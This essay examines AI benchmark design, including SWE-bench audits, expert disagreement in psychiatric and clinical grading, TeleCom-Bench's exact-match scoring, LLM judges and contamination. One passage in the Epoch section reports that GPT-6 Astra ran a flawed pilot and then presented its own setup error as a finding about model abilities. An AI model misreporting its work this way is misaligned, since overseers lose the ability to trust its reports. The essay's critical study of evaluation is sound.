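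A model can also pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. Only 482 tasks are free of the flaws that the engineers reported, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Weak tests could account for about 69 of these. For the rest, the model may have guessed the missing details or remembered them from training.

OpenAI has an interest in these findings, because unfair tests make its models look worse than they are. But it also reported tests that make models look better, and outsiders can easily check the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified.

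The audit also includes an explanation that applies well beyond software. Developers write issues, code and tests for each other, often over a long discussion, and don't intend them to form a self-contained exam question. A fault ticket and the repair that closed it have the same problem, because the engineer may have fixed something else on the same visit or learned the key fact in a phone call.

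OpenAI's own answer is to have experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing. This should make the tasks fairer, but the designers would then have to show that the new tasks resemble real work.

### Psychiatrists who disagree on principle

An engineer can often settle an argument about a coding test by running it, but in some other fields experts disagree about what a good answer is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied this disagreement in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* by having three certified psychiatrists rate AI responses to people describing mental health problems.

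The researchers wrote prompts about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying in severity and directness. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists practised using the scales in a 90-minute session. They then rated all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

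| Factor | ICC for a single rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Averaging the three ratings helped, but no factor rose above 0.556.

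In interviews, the experts described different priorities, which explain some of the gaps. Expert A cared most about whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B wanted responses that would keep people talking and lead them to seek help. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. On boundaries, Expert C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

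Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds. This is convincing for the boundaries factor, where Expert A's average was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1. A score of 3 would not represent either view.

They also read the negative alpha for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low, but the figures don't support this. A consistent difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, as in the earlier example with ratings of 4 and 2. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so on average the psychiatrists agreed weakly on which responses deserved higher scores.

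ICCs can also be low because nearly all the responses deserve about the same score, so small disagreements between experts account for most of the variation. Across the types of risk, ratings differed from the average by only about half a point. Low agreement of this kind is a problem for ranking four good models, but less of one for telling a dangerous response from a safe one.

The effect for high-risk cases is also small. Ratings differed from the average by 0.60 points on responses that might support suicidal thoughts and by 0.46 points on those about ADHD, a statistically significant gap of 0.14 points. The paper also describes 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so it's hard to tell whether Expert C, who gave the highest scores on these scales, found the responses more or less dangerous.

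The study had three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can show that serious disagreement happens but not how common it is. Nobody rated the same response twice, so it also can't measure how consistent each psychiatrist is. But Expert C's strict rule for boundaries is clear evidence that carelessness didn't cause all of the disagreement.

### NOHARM: a clinical set built from real consultations

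In other parts of medicine, experts can agree closely, particularly if designers choose cases and questions with agreement in mind. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a set from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician sends a written question to a specialist. *PhysicianBench* (2026) uses the same kind of record but turns each case into a task for an agent working in a patient record system.

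Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 consultations from Stanford Health Care. Three physicians sampled these for clinically important cases with enough detail, and picked 149 candidates in ten specialties. They changed details such as ages and lab values so nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then checked each case and its recommended care, and a case entered the set only if all its reviewers approved it. The final set has 100 cases, along with 1,000 variants that alter details without changing the right advice.

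The specialists made small changes in 61% of cases, adding missing information or other acceptable recommendations. The original specialist's reply was therefore usually too incomplete to use as an answer key, even though it had been good enough to send to a colleague.

To build the rubrics, the team asked eight language models for good and bad ways to manage each case, then merged similar suggestions, which reduced 17,278 options to 4,249. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the options from 1 to 9. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option without seeing each other's ratings. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that doing it could. The team counted harm as severe only if all three physicians did.

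In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is in two weeks. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the dose, contact her cancer specialist and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to give the infusion more slowly, with other drugs to reduce the risk of another reaction.

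The panel's ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options. This high figure isn't directly comparable with the psychiatrists' figures, because it isn't corrected for chance and appears to leave out options in the uncertain middle of the scale, where physicians would be most likely to disagree. Requiring every reviewer to approve a case also tends to exclude contested cases. Rating a specific action, such as ordering a urine test, is also easier than rating a whole conversation for empathy.

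Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, and the clinical tools did best. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something important.

The high share of omissions partly reflects the scoring. The strict automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the response only implied it. Physicians may also not expect every reply to list follow-up and counseling. But the options all came from language models, so the rubric may lack a useful action that none of the eight suggested. The team warns against treating the percentages as rates of harm to real patients.

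The team also ran a randomized study with 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. They scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than without AI, but often left out good suggestions it made and still scored below many AI systems working alone. The plans were graded with the same rubric, so the study shows that AI brought physicians closer to the specialists' recommendations, but it did not measure patients' health.

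### What designers can do about disagreement

The usual remedy is adjudication, in which another expert settles each disagreement. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of agents that research and write long reports, is a case where this works well. Annotators decided whether a report fully, partly or not at all contained the knowledge that each rubric item required. Their agreement was already high, with a kappa of 0.841 over 3,695 decisions. When they disagreed, a third annotator reread the relevant passages and chose a label. Since the answer is in the report, a careful third reader has a good chance of finding it.

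Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion or a ruling would help when their psychiatrists disagree. Discussion might only lead the experts to conform, and a ruling would force one of them to give up a reasonable view of good care. As Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." They recommend asking experts to state their approach beforehand, keeping each rating separate, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for human oversight when the system is in use.

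Designers can often reduce the problem by splitting a question. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether a response needs to say that it comes from an AI, but they would probably agree on whether a given response says so. An evaluation set could score whether the response includes this statement and let each clinic decide whether to require it. Engineers may disagree about whether to wait three minutes before clearing a "super cell" alarm. A designer could accept both plans, or report separate scores for operators with different policies. Separate scores are less convenient than a single ranking, which would hide a choice that belongs to the operator.

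Experts sometimes disagree because an item lacks information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the odds of disagreement doubled when a case had uncertainty that further information could remove. Adding the missing facts is cheaper than recruiting more physicians. But this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, while 81.8% was specific to individual cases and had no general cause that the study could identify. Designers therefore can't expect to predict most disagreements from the type of question, and need several experts to review the items themselves.

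AI checkers can make expert review affordable for large sets by directing experts to suspicious items, as OpenAI's filter did. Meta's automated filters for Harvest also matched human decisions fairly well, though they discarded some good tasks. But a filter based mainly on failures will tend to miss items that are too easy, so experts should also check a random sample of the remaining items, including some that every model gets right.

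### What ZTE reports about its experts

Xiao and colleagues only briefly describe the experts' work on TeleCom-Bench. Experts designed the templates for technical standards, audited the agent traces, and graded some open-ended answers to check the LLM judges.

The paper does not report how many engineers audited the traces, what information they had, whether more than one of them looked at each trace, or what share of the traces they changed. In the clinical set, the equivalent share was 61%, from which readers could see how far the original records fell short as answer keys. Without that figure, readers cannot judge the same for ZTE's original traces.

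The audit also covered only the traces. Xiao and colleagues describe no expert review of the finished questions from documents, which make up about three quarters of the benchmark.

The only agreement figure is an alpha of 0.82 between the LLM judges and the human experts on grading open-ended answers, which is good by the usual standard. It doesn't measure whether engineers agree with each other about the right repair for a fault. That agreement matters most for the 983 repair plans, because they are scored by exact match. ZTE could measure it by giving 100 of these items, without the answers, to three engineers who had not worked on them.

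## Answer keys and scoring

A repair record shows one fix that worked. Other fixes might also have worked, or worked better, but nobody tried them. A designer who turns the record into an answer key still has to decide which other responses to count as correct.

Any scoring rule can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a response that would have done the job, or accept one that would not. Let *p* be the share of a model's responses that are acceptable, *r* the share of acceptable responses that the rule rejects, and *a* the share of unacceptable responses that it accepts. Then

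score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose a scoring rule rejects 5% of good responses and accepts 20% of bad ones. A model that is right half the time would score 57.5%, and a model that is right 90% of the time would score 87.5%, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 30. The models stay in the right order because the rule's error rates are the same for both. If the rule rejects one model's good responses more often, perhaps because of how that model lays out its steps, the order can change.

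### Five scoring rules

| Scoring rule | Good responses it tends to reject | Bad responses it tends to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Right answers in different words, order or format | Lucky guesses, and answers that repeat a mistake in the key |
| Executable tests | Solutions that the test writers did not foresee | Incomplete work that the tests do not cover |
| Required evidence | Sound investigations by a route that nobody listed | Investigations that found the right facts without understanding them |
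| Rubric with an LLM judge | Correct answers that the rubric leaves out or the judge misreads | Fluent answers with errors that the judge misses |
| Expert grading | Methods that the expert would not use | Plausible plans that would fail in practice |

Exact match takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It suits items with one short answer, such as the eight listed causes in TeleLogs, but it rejects more correct answers as answers get longer. If each step of a model's repair plan has a 70% chance of matching the key, its three-step plans will match only 0.7³ = 34% of the time, even if every plan would work.

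Executable tests check what a response does instead of how it looks. Overly strict tests can still reject valid responses, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench. To test a repair plan this way, an evaluator could run it on a test base station with the same fault and see whether the alarm clears. Different valid plans would pass, but so would a plan that clears the alarm by resetting the whole station, unless a second test checks that users keep their service.

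Cloud-OpsBench, the set of injected cloud faults, also scores the evidence an agent collects. Wang and colleagues' annotators first decided which facts a diagnosis needs. Because each saved system is finite, they could then search all the saved tool responses and accept any that reveals one of those facts. In one case, customers can't pay because a database has stopped accepting changes. An agent can find this by looking up what the payment service depends on, picking out the order service and reading its logs.

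This method checks what the agent saw and ignores its account of its reasoning. An agent that ran every possible query would collect all the evidence even if it understood none of it, so Wang and colleagues also measure how efficient each investigation is. On a live network, nobody can list every response in advance, so designers are more likely to miss a valid one.

### What TeleCom-Bench reports

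Xiao and colleagues use three scoring rules in one benchmark. For multiple-choice questions they use macro-F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly chosen options and gives each class of answer equal weight. Three LLM judges grade the open-ended product questions on a five-point scale. They score tasks from agent workflows by exact match.

The team tested eight models: Doubao-pro, Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every item three times with its reasoning mode on, and the team took the majority answer.

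| Task | Scoring rule | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | Macro-F1 | 51.82% (GLM-4.7) | 70.97% (Grok 4.1) |
| Wired products | LLM judges | 54.68% (Gemini 2.5) | 62.60% (Grok 4.1) |
| Wireless products | LLM judges | 22.63% (GLM-4.7) | 73.04% (Qwen3-32B) |
| Core network products | LLM judges | 47.68% (GLM-4.7) | 66.79% (Grok 4.1) |
| Intent recognition | Exact match | 92.69% (GLM-4.7) | 94.52% (Qwen3-235B) |
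| Entity extraction | Exact match | 81.25% (GLM-4.7) | 99.72% (six models) |
| Event verification | Exact match | 12.95% (GLM-4.7) | 81.85% (Grok 4.1) |
| Tool invocation | Exact match | 45.54% (Qwen3-235B) | 94.06% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Root cause diagnosis | Exact match | 26.63% (GLM-4.7) | 71.49% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Solution generation | Exact match | 4.67% (Qwen3-235B) | 30.72% (Doubao-pro) |

All eight models scored above 90% on intent recognition, but none scored above 30.72% on solution generation, the task of writing a repair plan. Xiao and colleagues call this drop the "Execution Wall". They conclude that current models can link a symptom to its cause but can't turn the cause into a safe series of commands.

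Every model scores lower on solution generation than on any of the other five workflow tasks, including models that do well on those tasks.

The paper describes the wall as universal, but only two of the eight models meet its formal definition, a gap of more than 50 points between diagnosis and solution generation. Qwen3-235B has a gap of 66.8 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 has one of 57.4. Kimi K2 falls just short at 49.4, and GLM-4.7 has a gap of only 17.0 because it was poor at diagnosis too.

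Xiao and colleagues also say that product scores consistently below 70% confirm a blind spot for proprietary knowledge, but both Qwen models scored above 70% on wireless products. Scores on basic theory, which comes mostly from public material, are in much the same range as the product scores. Because the two kinds of question use different scoring rules, comparing their percentages would not show much about which subject the models know better.

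### What the detailed results show

An appendix to the paper breaks most of the scores into smaller sets. For diagnosis and repair, the results are as follows:

| Model | Diagnosis, "Fault Agent" set | Diagnosis, alarm analysis set | Repair plans, English | Repair plans, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 60.00% | 61.83% | 13.90% | 16.14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.52% | 43.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
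| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.86% | 43.13% | 9.42% | 1.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 59.8% | 38.76% | 0.45% | 44.39% |
| Grok 4.1 | 62.93% | 34.26% | 9.87% | 19.28% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.71% | 32.55% | 16.59% | 2.69% |
| Doubao-pro | 88.61% | 34.04% | 26.91% | 34.53% |
| Kimi K2 | 62.65% | 53.04% | 4.04% | 12.56% |

The headline diagnosis score is the unweighted average of the first two columns. Qwen3-235B's 71.49%, the best of the eight, combines a nearly perfect result with a mediocre one. The size of the gap depends on which set is used to represent diagnosis. Four models would have a gap of more than 50 points with the "Fault Agent" set alone, but none would with the alarm analysis set alone, and Doubao-pro's gap would then be about three points.

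The difference between languages is harder to explain as a lack of skill. The scores for repair plans are all consistent with a set of 223 items in each language, which would mean that Gemini 2.5 matched the key once in English and 99 times in Chinese. The equal sizes suggest that the two sets may be translations of each other, though Xiao and colleagues don't say so. If they are, Gemini could plan at least 99 of these repairs, and it is hard to see why it would lose nearly all of that ability in English. A mismatch in the output format, tool names or a translated key seems more likely.

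The effect doesn't always favor Chinese. GLM-4.7 matched 37 keys in English and only six in Chinese. It ranks second of the eight models in English and sixth in Chinese, while Gemini goes from seventh to first. An operator choosing a model from the combined score would miss these differences between languages.

Two sets of 223 make 446 items, but the paper lists 983 for solution generation. Xiao and colleagues may have tested only a subset, but they don't say how they chose it or why the numbers differ.

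The main results also differ from the breakdown. Qwen3-235B scores 4.67% on solution generation in the main results but 0.00% in both languages in the breakdown. On wireless products, the main scores for Doubao-pro and Kimi K2 leave out fault diagnosis. Averaging the two parts, as the paper does for the other models, would lower Doubao-pro from 61.99% to 45.1% and raise Kimi K2 from 64.81% to 70.2%.

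These look like slips in compiling the results, but the one for Qwen3-235B affects how to interpret the wall, because that model is the paper's main example of it. If the breakdown is right, Qwen3-235B failed all 446 items, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B got 67 right. A strong model that never succeeds may be consistently doing something the scoring rule rejects, such as adding text around its plan. A score of 4.67% would make a single cause like this less likely.

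The results for tool invocation complicate both explanations. In that task, models also choose tools, put them in order and supply their inputs, and six of the eight scored at least 84.5%, so exact match doesn't always prevent high scores on such answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.06% on tool invocation and 5.61% on repair plans, so it is unlikely to lack the ability to turn a goal into a sequence of tool calls. The repair plans may need harder decisions, or their answer keys may allow less variation.

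The results don't support Xiao and colleagues' claim that success at tool invocation is partly due to a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of a model's parameters are active at a time. They contrast DeepSeek-V3.2 with Qwen3-235B, which they call dense, meaning that all its parameters are active. But Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 22 billion active parameters, and Qwen3-32B, which is dense, scored 84.71%.

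High scores are also worth checking. Six models scored exactly 99.72% on entity extraction, which is about one error each in 365 items. If they all missed the same item, its key may be wrong. The intent recognition score is an average over seven smaller sets. The models scored only 75% to 87% on the set about network coverage, so they sort some requests less reliably than the average suggests.

### The plans for the "super cell" alarm

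The paper prints seven models' answers to the "super cell" item. The standard answer is to clear the IQ fragments, check whether the alarm has recovered and notify a person. According to Xiao and colleagues, the models gave unstructured advice or invented commands and failed to use the tools.

The printed answers only partly fit that description. At least two contain the clean-up and the recovery check, with the tools' names in brackets, and omit only the notification. Another has seven steps. The first three are to read the alarm's additional information, clear the fragments and wait three minutes to see whether the alarm recovers. If it does not, the remaining steps are to look at the alarm again, try another version of the clean-up, check once more and finally transfer the problem to technical support. This plan includes all three actions in the standard answer, in the same order, but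 would still fail under exact match because of the extra steps.

There is also a case for leaving out the notification. The tool list describes notifying a person as a step for on-site hardware work or for cases where no suitable tool is available, and here the prompt named a suitable tool. The standard answer makes sense if the notification is a fallback for when the clean-up fails, but it doesn't state that condition. Following it literally would mean calling an engineer even after the alarm has cleared.

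The plans also specify different options for the clean-up. Some use the option named in the prompt, and one uses a variant with "NR" (5G radio) in its name. The variant could be a harmless choice or a command that does nothing on this station. The printed standard answer doesn't specify an option, and the paper doesn't explain whether the scoring takes options into account.

One of the models that checked the alarm first cited "requirement #8" as its reason. The printed prompt has no numbered list of requirements. If the full prompt told models to check first, the standard answer violates it. The model may also have misread the requirement or made it up.

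Majority voting is also harder to apply to repair plans than to single labels, where two of three answers will often agree. Three plans can easily differ in a step or an option, leaving no majority, and Xiao and colleagues don't describe what happens then.

### How much of the wall could come from scoring

Exact match will rarely accept a bad repair plan by luck, so *a* is close to zero if the keys are sound. The share of acceptable plans is then roughly the score divided by 1 − *r*. Doubao-pro scored 30.72% on repair plans and 61.33% on diagnosis. For scoring alone to explain the difference, exact match would have to reject about half of its acceptable plans. The printed answers make that conceivable, but one example can't establish a rate. The formula doesn't help with a score of zero, because a model would get zero if all its plans were bad or if exact match rejected all the good ones.

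The models may well be weak at planning repairs. Writing a safe repair is harder than naming a cause, and a missing check can matter. Even Gemini in Chinese, the best result in either language, missed more than half the items. A score of 30.72% on 446 items has a standard error of only about 2.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the low scores. But the published results don't show how much is due to poor planning and how much to differences in format or valid plans missing from the key. They are therefore a weak basis for comparing the models with the 95% threshold that Xiao and colleagues set for autonomous use.

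ZTE could estimate how many rejected plans would have worked by having engineers review a random sample of them, without seeing the key or the models' names. If they judged that 20 of 100 rejected plans from Doubao-pro would have worked, its estimated success rate would rise from 30.7% to about 44.6%. Running the plans on test equipment would be better, because it would catch plans that look right to an engineer but fail.

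Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study. By October 2026, Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-4.7, had released GLM-5.3 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The study's scores therefore don't measure how well current models plan repairs. A rerun would need a better scoring rule as well as newer models, because a stronger model may find more good plans that aren't in the answer key.

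### What an LLM judge's agreement leaves out

A judge that reads for meaning can accept an answer whose wording nobody anticipated. Xiao and colleagues compared their judges with human experts as well as with each other, and got the alpha of 0.82 mentioned earlier. But the paper doesn't name the judges or report how many answers and experts the figure is based on, and a single average can't show whether the judges scored some models more strictly than others.

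Average agreement between judges can hide a difference in strictness, as it does in the free-text 5G study by Sengupta and colleagues. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models graded 100 fault analyses by Claude Haiku 4.5, and pairs of judges agreed on 90% of them on average. But GPT-5.5 accepted 82 of the analyses, while the Gemini judges accepted about 94 each. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict as each Gemini judge on 86. These totals imply that GPT-5.5 rejected about 13 analyses that a given Gemini judge accepted, and accepted only about one that the Gemini judge rejected.

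Because the judges accepted most of the analyses, they would often have agreed by chance. For GPT-5.5 and one Gemini judge, the expected disagreement is about 0.212, so

*α* = 1 − 0.14/0.212 ≈ 0.34,

which is poor by the usual standard. A team with only one judge would have reported either 82% or 94%, depending on its choice. The judges' grades can't settle which is closer to the truth. That would take engineers, or a test of the recommended repairs.

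On questions about specifications, Sengupta and colleagues interpret high agreement among judges as a sign that the low scores reflect real limits in the models. Agreement makes random grading errors less likely, but judges can share a mistake. Sengupta and colleagues told the judges to rely mainly on their own knowledge of telecoms and to treat the reference answer as a guide. That helps when the reference answer is incomplete, but a judge that makes the same factual error as the tested model may accept a wrong answer. The reference answer should carry more weight for questions about a private manual that the judge has never seen.

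Even perfect agreement between markers doesn't make a score valid. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Markers would all give a pupil the same score, but that score would be poor evidence of how well the pupil writes.

LLM judges may also prefer text that resembles their own. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes a study in which Meta AI replaced sections of published computer-science papers with versions written by a model. LLM judges preferred the model's version to the experts' original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. A judge given a standard rubric scored the model's version higher every time. Meta then developed rubrics meant to make judges favor expert writing, but according to Novaknown, the human evidence for the result consists of 38 judgments, 18 of them by researchers rating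 sections of their own papers.

Preferences about academic prose may not carry over to answers about network equipment. A designer could still check the judge for this bias by having engineers grade a sample of each tested model's answers and reporting the judge's wrongful rejections and acceptances separately for each model.

### Grading by people who know the job

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used human grading to test whether models could do Epoch's own work. In its October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about the same context as a new employee, and got one attempt with no human help.

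In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch's researchers judged the models' results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier items, so 65% doesn't mean that Epoch could automate two-thirds of the work.

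Knowledge of the job helps graders catch mistakes like one GPT-6 Astra made in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment ran and that the report contained a finding might have passed this, but a researcher could see that the finding came from a mistake in the setup.

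Epoch's average gives credit for partial work, so it can be fairly high even when no task is done well enough for the result to be used. TeleCom-Bench's exact match gives no partial credit, so a plan with one debatable omission gets the same score as a dangerous one. A designer can avoid both problems by reporting the share of responses that are fit to use alongside the average share of requirements met.

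Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard. Even the best benchmark results therefore did not guarantee work that Epoch would accept from an employee.

Epoch's average score also depends on which tasks are included. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but the average no longer describes the full range of Epoch's work.

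The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard instead of an employer's. It gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

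Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, analyzed the failures at launch. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% fell below the quality a client would accept, and 35.7% had incomplete or malformed files, including videos that stopped early and empty folders. Scores have risen since then, so these shares may not describe current agents, but the incomplete or malformed files help clarify when format should count. A client can't use an empty folder, so a submission like that has failed at the job itself.

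The same test would work for ZTE's repair plans. If a maintenance system will carry out a plan automatically, bad formatting is a failure, and designers can measure it by checking whether the system accepts and completes the plan. If an engineer will read the plan first, a different layout does no harm, and an extra check should lower the model's score only if it makes the repair worse.

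## Confidentiality, leaked answers and ageing items

An outsider with TeleCom-Bench's repair items, answer keys and model responses could probably find out why Gemini 2.5 scored so differently in English and Chinese. But operational records often contain details about a company's customers, network or software that it can't publish. Publishing the answers also lets AI developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. Designers therefore have to balance outside scrutiny against keeping the records and answers secret.

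### What designers remove from the records

Network data can include GPS coordinates and IMSIs, the numbers that identify subscribers' SIM cards. Xiao and colleagues replaced both with hashes, which are random-looking strings computed from the original values. The same value always gives the same hash, so a model can still match alarms that came from the same place.

But hashing turns similar inputs into unrelated strings. Cells at 31.2000° N, 121.6000° E and 31.2000° N, 121.6100° E are about 950 m apart, but nobody can calculate that from the hashes. One of the eight causes in TeleLogs is a cell that covers a distance of more than 1 km, and a model could not check for this with hashed positions. A designer can calculate the distances before hashing and keep them as a separate field, though Xiao and colleagues don't mention doing so.

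Hashing can also protect people less than it seems to. An IMSI has up to 15 digits, and the first five or six identify the country and network. If an attacker knows a five-digit prefix, only 10 billion IMSIs are possible. A program that hashes a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds and match each hash to its subscriber. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this. Xiao and colleagues call their hashing irreversible but do not mention a key.

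Companies often hide the names of the measurements in equipment readings and rescale the values to conceal their true size. In *TelecomTS*, Feng, Varvarigos and colleagues (2025) measured how much rescaling can reduce model performance. They built a small 5G network in a laboratory and recorded 18 measurements every tenth of a second. They caused one type of fault with a radio jammer and created ten others by altering the recorded data. They then tested five models designed for such readings, with and without the original average and spread of each measurement.

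One of these models, Informer, identified the type of fault in 65.6% of cases without this information and 80.0% with it. All five models improved on this task. But Informer's accuracy at recognizing what the phone was being used for hardly changed, from 99.3% to 99.6%, so how much rescaling reduces accuracy depends on the question. The exact figures may not apply to language models or live networks, especially as the team decided how most of the faults would affect the readings.

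Changing a lab value in a clinical case can change which treatment is correct, so it matters that specialists checked the NOHARM cases after Wu and colleagues altered them. Source code is harder to disguise because an agent needs it to do the task.

### How much designers release

A full release lets anyone check the answer keys and rerun the test, while a partial release gives outsiders a sample. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2023) collected 9,070 questions on running IT systems for *OpsEval* and published 20% of them, keeping the rest secret to prevent leaks. SWE-Bench Pro also has a public part and a private one. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, the private part uses code from startups.

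A third party can also run a hidden set and publish only the scores. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, and the records may still leave the organisation. If the evaluator tests a commercial model over the internet, the model's provider receives every question.

The last option is to release only the method. Jha and colleagues could not publish Meta's code, so they shared their classifier prompts and their instructions for human reviewers. Kim and Lee released the program behind BTS-AgentBench, which another organization could adapt to its own sensor data and run on its own computers. Sharing the method helps other companies build similar tests, but nobody outside Meta can check the Harvest scores.

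Xiao and colleagues said they would release TeleCom-Bench's data and code. *Hybrid AI for AI-Native RAN Control* (Aroua, Arouk and Alizadeh, 2026), a later survey of AI for mobile networks, lists the benchmark as "partially released" but does not specify which part, so it is unclear whether the disputed repair plans are public.

| Evaluation set | Source of the items | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
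| TeleQnA | Research papers, standards and other public text | All items |
| TeleLogs | Simulated drive tests | All items |
| TelecomTS | A laboratory network | All items |
| OpsEval | Textbooks, exams and material from 11 companies | 20% of the questions |
| TeleCom-Bench | Public and vendor documents, live networks | An unspecified part |
| Harvest | Developers' requests and code at Meta | The method |

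The fully open sets use public text, a simulation or a laboratory. Outsiders can only partly check the sets that draw on companies' own records, or can't check them at all.

### How researchers detect contamination

A model that remembers an answer can get the same score as one that works it out. Designers can put a canary string, a unique random sequence of characters, in their test files to make this contamination easier to prevent and detect. Developers can filter any file that contains the string out of their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on one of those files.

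Another method uses a model's loss on a text, which is low when the model gives that text a high probability. A much lower loss on test items than on similar new items suggests that the model was trained on the test items. Liu and colleagues include a test of this kind. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

Designers who release only some of their items can also check for contamination by comparing scores on the public and hidden items. OpsEval has about 1,814 public questions and 7,256 hidden ones. For a model that gets about 70% of both right, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 2.4 points. But Liu and colleagues selected the public questions instead of drawing them at random, so they may be easier or harder than the rest. A gap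 is better evidence of contamination if other models don't have it.

### OpenAI's audit of memorized answers

The most detailed public evidence on leaked answers comes from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which also covered the flawed tests discussed earlier. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework involved, might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

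OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the task. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 itself had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples. OpenAI concluded that all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

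In one of the stronger published examples, Gemini received only a task's ID and correctly stated both the problem, that usernames could end with a line break, and the new pattern that fixed it. That is hard to explain without contamination.

GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It reproduced both lines of code that the original fix added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this an exact copy of the fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function. Its version would reject valid logins on sites that use another identifier, such as an email address, in place of a username.

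Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The fix deleted that comment and the code below it, so both were in the version every agent receives at the start of the task. The quotation is therefore good evidence that Claude had seen Astropy's code, but weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized, so the audit can't show how much contamination raised the scores. It does show how contamination and flawed tests can combine. A model that has memorized a fix may reproduce details that an unfair test requires, while a more capable model that hasn't memorized it fails.

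OpenAI's method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI reported in its later audit that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. Better models could explain much of that rise, but it's impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

### How private answers can leak

Public models are less likely to have seen private records, but a vendor can train its own model on its manuals. This is reasonable preparation for work on the vendor's equipment, as it would be for an engineer. Training on the test questions, or on other questions generated from the same passages, is a problem because the model may then do well on familiar wording and worse on new faults. Aroua and colleagues raise a similar concern about Tele-Eval, a telecom test whose questions come from the same family of documents its designers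 used to train models.

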